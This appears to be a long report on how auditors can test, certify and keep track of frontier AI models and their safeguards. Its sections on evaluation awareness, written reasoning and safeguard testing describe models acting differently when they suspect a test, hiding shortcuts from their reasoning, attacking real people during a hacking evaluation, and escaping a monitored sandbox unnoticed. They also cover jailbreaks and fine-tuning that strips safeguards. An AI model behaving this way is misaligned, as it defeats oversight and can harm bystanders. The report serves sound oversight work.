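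An auditor can get a much more useful result from the same 3,000 trials by limiting the claim to requests from people seriously trying to build a weapon. If 1,000 of the billion requests a day were of this kind, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean about one failure a day, rather than up to a million. Even one a day is too many. The estimate also holds only if the auditor's requests resemble the ones real attackers send.

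### Why real use breaks the formula

The formula assumes that each trial gives the auditor new information. Kelly and colleagues' results show that this assumption can fail badly when testers repeat questions. They asked every question six times, collecting 3,264 answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If the tries were independent, it would have answered a given question correctly four times in a row about 91.5% of the time. The actual figure was 97.5%, because the model got most questions right every time and a few wrong every time.

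Repeating a question therefore told the testers little about that model. If a similar model got all 3,264 answers right, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.09%. Counting each question as a single trial gives 3/544, or about 0.55%, six times as high.

Failures in real use also come in clusters. If someone posts online a way to get past a chatbot's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it within hours. A company's software may send a model the same wording a million times a day, and can get the same bad answer each time.

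Real requests also differ from the tested ones. People write in languages the testers don't speak, upload strange files and carry on conversations for weeks. Attackers' requests differ most, because attackers look for requests that make the model fail and then reuse them. Even a failure rate of one in a million on random requests offers little protection against an attacker who has already found a request that works.

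Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect the "construct and ecological validity" of their tests, which means that a test should measure what it claims to measure, under conditions like those of real use. Even careful testers make mistakes. In their final quality check, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions that people could answer, because of faults such as ambiguous pictures or wrong answer keys. An auditor who finds a failure should therefore first check the test for errors.

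### Right once, wrong the next time

Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, measured how reliably models do easy tasks. They wrote 136 questions in four versions each, changing details such as names or layout, and gave them to 18 models that had no access to tools. Four people had also answered the original version of each question, and 90.8% of their answers were right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.2% to 63.0%, although refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of the shortfall. Nearly every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in almost every group of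 four versions, so the models were usually able to answer correctly but did so inconsistently.

These figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers. The test also contained no harmful requests, so it gives only indirect evidence about safeguards. Still, an auditor can no longer infer from a high average score, or from a correct answer to one version of a question, that a model will do a simple task every time. For a safety test, this means making each request in several wordings, trying each wording several times, and reporting how often the model passed every attempt.

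### When the tests run out

Many safety frameworks depend on showing that a model is below some level of ability. To show this, testers need tasks hard enough that the model fails them, and such tasks are becoming scarce.

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because models could complete nearly all of the test tasks. When a model fails few tasks, testers have little evidence of the limit of its ability.

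METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would catch up with a new set of tasks four times as long as today's limit in about seven months.

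Making such a set is expensive, because people have to do the tasks first to show how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. A whole AAL-2 audit might cost as much.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single horizon estimate, although safety thresholds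 usually depend on a single estimate.

METR can still find tasks that models do badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks can support a claim that a model lacks an ability, but human experts have to grade them, and two auditors may disagree.

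An auditor can therefore no longer infer that a model is below a danger threshold just because it did not exceed the highest level on an existing test. The evidence must include relevant tasks above that level that the model failed despite serious effort. Without them, the auditor can only offer a judgement, as METR did when it wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

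### When a model suspects a test

To learn what a model tends to do when nobody is checking, as opposed to what it can do, testers put it in a realistic situation and watch. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The method depends on the model behaving as if the simulation were real.

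Models increasingly show *evaluation awareness*, which means they recognize that they are probably being tested. In AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026).

That figure counts how often the possibility of a test came up, but a model can consider that possibility without changing its behaviour. A model that also suspected a test whenever it did real work might behave the same in both. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real work and acts differently in each. AISI found some evidence of this, too. Its December paper reported that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to ifeng, a Chinese news site.

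Auditors can't rely on a model to disclose that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who only searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

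Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much. The audit overstated the model's safety if suspicion made it more careful, and understated it if the model took more risks because it thought nothing was real.

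According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Opus 4.6.

An auditor can no longer infer from good behaviour in a test that a model will behave well in use, unless separate evidence shows that it acts the same when it suspects a test. Bad behaviour in a test can still be evidence of how a model will behave in use. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

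Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is not real. This seems right, because a model that wrongly believes it is being tested can do real damage. Tests of behaviour are therefore like tests of ability, in that an auditor can learn a lot from one bad result and much less from a long run of good ones.

### How far to trust written reasoning

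Evaluators have used models' written reasoning to find out why a model did something. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. That argument works only if a model that was underperforming on purpose would have revealed this in its written reasoning.

Training can weaken that connection, and Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for earning a good grade without doing the task properly also reached a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any product, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng.

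During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

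In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An auditor with access to training records can check whether a developer follows the same rule, and should do so before relying on that reasoning.

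Models also need to write out less of their reasoning than they used to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's December post, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

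If a model's written reasoning, usually called its *chain of thought*, shows no harmful plan, an auditor can no longer infer that the model had none. The text is still useful when it does reveal something, and long tasks may still force a model to write down much of its plan. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, another LessWrong post, argues that nobody yet knows how far such monitoring can be trusted to catch everything that matters.

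### What evaluators can do about it

A failure to find an ability is more informative when evaluators have tried harder to elicit it. They can give the model better tools, more attempts and more time to reason, or train it further on the subject. Google's Argon report has sections on elicitation, and its assessment of weapons risks also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The auditor should report the effort along with the result. "Five specialists worked for six weeks and could not get useful help from the model" is much more informative than "the model lacks this ability", because the reader can judge whether a likely attacker would do better. The statement becomes less useful as attackers get better tools.

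Asking more questions also helps when monitoring a model's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors caught more when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitors the reasoning behind its replies. This takes little extra work, although a model that left something out the first time may do so again.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. An evaluator can then suppress the internal activity that accompanies this suspicion and run the test again. If the model behaves worse the second time, its suspicion may have been making it look safer, and the size of the difference would begin to answer cheema's complaint. Evaluators have used this kind of steering on Claude Mythos Preview, but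 steering can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to suspicion, and an unchanged result doesn't prove that the suspicion is gone.

#### Safety cases

A *safety case* lets an auditor combine several imperfect pieces of evidence. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Suppose the claim is that a chatbot will not help an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's computers. The developer might argue that a filter blocks nearly all such requests, that a second system monitors the chatbot's answers, and that staff close an attacker's account within an hour.

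The format makes it easier to find the weak step. If the filter misses one harmful request in 100 and the monitor misses one harmful answer in 100, the developer may multiply the two rates and claim that only one in 10,000 gets through. That is correct only if the two systems fail independently. If the wording that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the true figure could be as high as one in 100. An auditor can check this by testing the monitor only on harmful requests that passed the filter.

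A safety case that relies on weak evidence is still weak. If one step is "the model has no wish to deceive us" and the only support is good behaviour in tests, evaluation awareness undermines the whole argument, because the model may have behaved well only because it detected the tests. The developer writes the case and has an incentive to make it persuasive, so the auditor's most useful job is to look for flaws that would defeat it. Finding one shows that the argument fails, though the model may still be safe for some other reason.

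#### Testing safeguards instead of intentions

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by assuming the worst about the model or its users and testing whether the safeguards hold. They then don't have to predict what the model would do, only check whether the surrounding systems would stop it.

AISI's testers do this with "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways past a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Another team can try to repeat this result. But several hours is not long for a determined criminal, and the first person to succeed can share the method with others.

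The same approach works for a model that might act against its developer. In AISI's December paper, as ifeng describes it, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running software. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safety protections off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

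The 45% leaves out runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The 16% is useful for describing how often the model escaped unnoticed when researchers asked it to, but an auditor judging the monitor needs the 45%, which covers only runs in which the model tried. Even the 45% may be too low if the model did not try its best.

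### Which claims an auditor can check

When no test supports a claim, a developer can often replace it with a narrower one that an auditor can check. "Our model is safe" might become "our safeguards withstood four testers for 200 hours". The table sorts some common claims by how far current methods can support them.

| Claim | Can an auditor check it? | What the auditor can do, and what stays open |
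|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests it reports and got these scores | Now | Inspect the records and repeat a sample |
| The model can do a particular dangerous task | Now | Find one success and rule out cheating |
| The model fails less than once in 1,000 on a defined set of cases | Now | Run 3,000 independent trials from that set without a failure |
| The safeguards withstood a named team for a stated time | Now | Repeat the attack with a team of similar skill |
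| The model lacks a dangerous ability | In part | Report the best efforts to draw it out; a better team might succeed |
| The model does an easy task reliably | In part | Repeat the task in many wordings; untested wordings may still fail |
| The written reasoning shows why the model acted | In part | Compare it with the model's actions and check how the developer trained it; some reasoning may be missing |
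| The model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test | In part | Suppress signs of suspicion and compare; the method is still unsettled |
| The monitor would catch a model that tried to escape | In part | Stage attempts; a more capable model may find others |
| The model fails less than once in ten million across all real use | Not by any known test | Nobody can draw a representative sample of future requests and attacks |
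| The model has no harmful aim that it would pursue in a new situation | Not by any known test | Good behaviour in tests is compatible with such an aim |
| Nobody will ever get past the safeguards | Not by any known test | Every test covers a limited number of attackers and methods |
| The model is safe for every use | Not by any known test | The list of uses has no end |

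## How long a certificate stays true

Even the claims that an auditor can check today describe the model only as it was during the tests. A developer can alter a chatbot for every user in an afternoon without telling anyone, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". A boiler changes mostly through rust and wear, which usually take years and which inspectors know how to look for, and the manufacturer can't alter it once it is in a customer's basement.

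### What can change after the audit

Most obviously, a certificate can go out of date when the developer releases a new version of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, so a certificate issued in March would have described a version that users no longer had. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to the previous one.

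A product can also change while its model stays the same, which auditors call *configuration drift*. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced this to three unrelated product changes. In one, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the screen seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. In another, according to Anthropic, it told the model to give shorter answers by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. It removed the line four days later.

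The model's weights had not changed, so an auditor who compared them before and after would have found no difference. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first either. These changes affected quality, but changing a system prompt can affect safety as easily. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. A developer can loosen a filter just as quickly, for example after complaints that it blocks harmless questions.

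A developer can also add tools or memory after the audit. A model with memory may read a malicious instruction in a document on Monday and act on it on Friday. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that Google DeepMind's argument for the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not specify whether it covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. A reader therefore can't tell whether adding memory would invalidate the argument.

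Large services also route requests between models and servers, and users rarely know which one answered. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, an auditor who sent 100 requests in the first weeks would have had a 45% chance of missing the fault.

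Customers can change a model themselves if the developer sells fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one study in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and another in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. A hospital that trains a certified model on its own records may therefore make the model less safe and have no reason to suspect it. A certifier can exclude fine-tuned versions from the certificate or test some typical ones.

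A certificate can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed, because people find better ways to draw out capabilities it already had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An auditor's finding that a closed model withstood attack could therefore lose its value when a rival publishes the weights of a similar model.

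### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b as it could its GPT-4o update, because it had published the model's weights. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads at over 3 million a month. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters that came with it and train away its safeguards. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards.

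One team cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Developers have tried to make models resist such tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites researchers who reversed these defences with fewer than 100 training examples.

The Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, and the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It explains that the developer of an open-weight model can't see who misuses it, and that a repair works only if the companies building on the model install it. It therefore recommends that developers set the warning levels in their tests more cautiously than for closed models. It adds that running and retraining the largest models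 takes a lot of computing power and skill, which limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups.

A certifier can still make two useful statements about an open-weight model. One is about the file, which is easier to identify than a closed model. Anyone who has the file can compute its checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does, and compare it with the one on the certificate. But the checksum doesn't help someone who uses a modified copy through another company's app.

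The other statement is about what the model can do after skilled testers have removed its safeguards. If they fine-tune it for weeks and it still gives no useful help with a weapon, the finding doesn't depend on protections that a user can delete. A developer can improve its chances of passing by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk in some studies, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. These tests have to come before the model is published, because if the certifier finds a flaw later, it can withdraw the certificate but not the copies already in use.

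### Ten times in a year

AI capability could advance considerably between audits. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If the best public models can now complete 27-hour tasks half the time, in a year they could do the same with tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

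This assumes that the trend holds for the whole year. Earlier trends were slower. METR (2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and about 131 days for the period since 2023.

| Time since the tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
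| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 18 times | 32 times |

The last row is relevant because audits take time. If an auditor spends six months testing a model and then issues a one-year certificate, the oldest results are 18 months old when the certificate expires.

The growth is in the best models available, not in the one the auditor tested. It therefore affects a certificate for one fixed version less than a certificate for a whole company, which will have newer models by the next audit. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once its models reach a horizon of 100 hours, and its best model is at 27. At the current pace, its models would pass 100 hours in just under seven months. An annual auditor would find the developer well below the threshold at one audit and learn at the next that it had crossed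 the threshold about five months earlier.

Developers can allow for this by setting an alarm well below the real threshold. In its document on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google assumes that if a model stays below the alarm, no model built before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level. If tests are a year apart and time horizons double every 3.6 months, that assumption holds only if the alarm is set at a tenth of the dangerous time horizon or lower. The reviewers of Google's safety case add that the company is working to introduce many of the abilities that would undermine the safety case, because they also make the product more useful.

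The tenfold figure describes the trend fairly reliably. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would put annual growth between about 8 and 13 times. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested. The figure is less reliable as a guide to danger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. A certificate about hacking may therefore go out of date sooner than one about biological weapons.

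### Certificates with conditions

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, adds an end date for each piece of evidence. Auditors would review the evidence on that date or when something it depended on changed, whichever came first. They would not have to repeat every test. If a developer gave its model a web browser, for example, the auditor would repeat the hacking tests but not the inspection of the building where the weights are stored.

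Auditors could write such conditions into a report today, and certifiers in information security and aviation already use similar ones. But there is no agreed definition of a material change to an AI model. Developers update models almost weekly, so a certificate that lapsed with every update would rarely be valid. If developers can decide for themselves which updates count, they may never report any.

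Small changes also add up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each new configuration with the previous one. If each weekly update made a model refuse 1% fewer harmful requests than the previous version did, no single comparison would look alarming, but after 50 updates the model would refuse about 40% fewer. So auditors should also compare each version with the one they originally tested.

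Reviews after a release, a large training run or a serious incident need no new technology either, only a contract that obliges the developer to report these events. The EU's Code of Practice already ties outside tests to releases. Incidents are a less dependable trigger because somebody has to notice them first. OpenAI did not discover three of its June incidents until August or September.

### Watching for changes from outside

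Continuous monitoring could catch changes that a developer doesn't report. Chauvin and colleagues built a very cheap monitor and ran it for more than four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses that customers' software uses to reach a particular model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of one), along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average for each 24-hour period with the next and flagged only very large jumps.

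In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a set of algebra questions. On live services, it found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models run by hosting companies. None of the four companies the researchers contacted confirmed a change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly.

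An alarm of this kind shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause, which could be a weakened safeguard or merely different chips. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned the necessary probabilities. A provider could also learn to recognise the letter "x" and answer it consistently. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how to detect changes when the monitor sees only the model's answers. Auditors can already use tools like these to decide when to look more closely, but not yet to establish that a certificate is still valid.

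### Is the audited model the one in use?

Monitoring can't help if the developer gave the auditor a different model from the start. A company that hosts a model might also replace it with a cheaper one, or with a *quantized* copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by quantized models from text generated by the originals. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

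*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a provider sends only a small share of requests to a different model. The auditor needs a copy of the genuine weights for comparison and must allow for honest differences in how companies run the same model. This method is practical for open-weight models, but few outsiders will ever have a closed model's weights.

An auditor inside the company can check more easily, by comparing the checksum of the weights it tested with that of the weights on the company's servers, and doing the same for the system prompt and filters. These checks would have exposed the line added to Claude Code's system prompt, but the auditor would also have had to compare the default settings to notice the reduced reasoning. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to confirm that the tested and deployed systems match from AAL-2 upwards. The auditor still has to trust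 that the company has shown it the right servers. Secure hardware, which Cai and colleagues consider promising, could provide stronger proof, but providers would have to adopt it. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer are further from practical use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

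### What can wait a year

Much of what an auditor examines changes more slowly than the model. Brundage and colleagues think a deep review once or twice a year is enough for governance, safety culture, incident response and security. The people who approve releases and the rules they follow may well stay the same through a dozen model updates. This is a good argument for Illinois's annual audit, which examines whether a developer followed its own framework rather than testing what its latest model can do.

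An annual auditor can also cover the fast changes indirectly, by taking a sample of the year's updates and checking whether the company tested each one before release. If the company did so consistently, that is some evidence about next month's update too, which a test of this month's model can't provide. This approach works only if the company's tests are good enough, however, and Anthropic's did not at first catch the faults in Claude Code.

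Security can also change suddenly. An auditor who finished reviewing OpenAI in August 2026 could have described the filter and kill switch that failed on 20 September, and the company has since changed how it contains models during training. After an incident like that, the auditor would need to check the new controls within weeks rather than wait for its annual visit the following summer.

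## Who accredits the auditors

A customer who finds a certificate on a developer's website usually can't tell whether the certifier did careful work. In older industries, a national accreditation body checks the certifier, and that body is itself recognized by a government or under an international agreement.

Suppose a hospital in India is considering software from an American company that a British certifier has certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. The hospital can look up whether UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has accredited the certifier. UKAS and its Indian counterpart belong to an arrangement whose members recognise one another's accreditations.

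Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a nonprofit registered in New Zealand, has run this arrangement since 1 January 2026. It replaced two older organisations and kept their system of peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies examine one another against the standard ISO/IEC 17011 (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). Kuch and Kirmes note that in Europe each accreditation body also needs its government's authority.

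Internationally, the chain of oversight ends with accreditation bodies evaluating one another. They have a reason to be strict, because one careless member devalues everyone's certificates, but knowing that their peers will evaluate them in turn also encourages leniency.

### What the ISO rules ask

Different standards apply to different kinds of checker:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What that body can check in AI |
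|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Whether certifiers and laboratories are competent and impartial |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | How a developer runs its work |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The same certifiers, when they certify the management of AI | The same, with extra rules for AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products | An AI system with all its components |
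| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A dataset, model, program or piece of hardware |

India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) publishes the form it uses to review certifiers' documents, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists where its manuals address each clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, and the assessors mark yes or no and add comments.

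Many of the clauses protect impartiality. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not do a client's internal audits under another name. Staff who have worked as consultants for a client normally wait two years before they audit it. For example, an accredited certifier could not help one of the six companies in the White House accord write its January standards and then certify how that company manages AI.

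Certification runs in three-year cycles, with a two-stage audit at the start, a surveillance visit in each of the next two years and a full renewal in the third. Between audits, the client must report without delay anything that may affect its management system. The examples listed in the requirement include new owners, key staff and sites, and major changes to procedures. They do not include a new model, although a certifier could add a duty to report one to its contract.

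The rules on access are stricter than those in the embedded assessors' agreements. Before the audit, the certifier asks the client what material it can't show, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must tell the client that the audit can't take place.

The audits are short, however. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives the number of auditor-days expected under ISO/IEC 42006. A company with 126 to 175 people working on AI needs nine auditor-days if it only develops or provides AI systems, and 17.5 if it has several roles. Three auditors could finish the longer audit in about six working days. Frontier developers are larger and would need more time. By comparison, an audit at even the lowest AI Assurance Level, AAL-1, takes a few weeks to a few months.

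### What accreditation leaves untested

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July of that year, sets out what an auditor of AI management needs:

- an education equivalent to a university degree;
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least a year's experience with AI;
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management;
- ten days of auditing experience, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years.

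A data protection specialist with a year of AI-related experience could meet all of these requirements. The leader of an audit team normally needs experience of three AI management audits, but for up to two years after 2025, three information security audits can substitute. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality and bias, and be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. The competence rules do not mention red-teaming or any other method of finding dangerous capabilities.

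That is reasonable for a standard about managing a company, but a legislator who reads "accredited AI auditor" may well assume that the auditor can also test a model for danger. To prevent a related mistake, ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

A management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit", according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 that NABCB reproduces. Illinois calls for an audit of compliance with its Act, so an accredited certifier working there would be doing a different job from the one it is accredited to do.

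Certifiers cannot easily add the missing skills, because ISO forbids them to outsource any of the work on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. They can bring in individual experts, but an expert works alongside an auditor and may not act as one. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, expect a lead auditor to subcontract specialities such as biology.

Laboratories and product certifiers come closer to testing the model itself. But Kuch and Kirmes argue that a test that helps a developer improve its model isn't ready for certification until experts have agreed on the method internationally, validated it and, where possible, calibrated it. They suggest that standards bodies may need to create synthetic datasets that laboratories could use to check their own procedures. This could work for measuring bias in a dataset, but it suits red-teaming less well because good testers change their approach after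 each answer. If an accreditor made every team follow the same script, the results would be easier to compare, but the best team would find fewer problems.

A proficiency test could avoid this problem. Laboratories already take such tests, in which several of them analyse the same sample and an organiser compares their results. For AI, the organiser could train a model to hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, such as the ability to explain how to make an invented chemical, and give each team two weeks to find it by any method. Failing would be a clear warning about a team's competence, but passing would be only modest evidence of it, because a planted skill may be easier to find than one that a model picked up in ordinary training.

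Accreditors review documents and also watch certifiers at work. In September 2025, UKAS was observing certifiers in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven, including BSI and Schellman, were then close to accreditation for AI management systems, and 12 more had applications in progress. An assessor who watches a management audit can judge how well the certifier audits management systems, but not whether it can test a model.

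### Inspecting audits after they are finished

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks auditors' completed work. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors had approved their accounts. Until then the profession had largely policed itself. Firms that audit listed companies have to register with the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and budget.

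The board's inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. They choose some finished audits, read the working papers, question the audit team and decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits but keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

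Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. They also want the evaluation field to set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so that a team could be endorsed for cyberattacks without expertise in biology. Developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers could start sooner, without a new law, by paying for public assessments of auditors' work.

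An inspector can catch things that an accreditor would miss. Suppose an auditor with excellent staff and manuals reports that two weeks of red-teaming got no useful help with toxins from a model. An inspector who reads the transcripts might find that the testers gave up after the first refusal.

To do that, the inspector needs the transcripts. Illinois allows a developer to keep its materials on its own premises and to restrict copying and note-taking, so an auditor's files may contain little of the evidence behind its report. A law would have to give inspectors access to the developer's records as well, and require the developer to keep a copy of the model the auditor tested. The inspectors would also need to be about as skilled as the best auditors, and would have to be recruited from the same small group.

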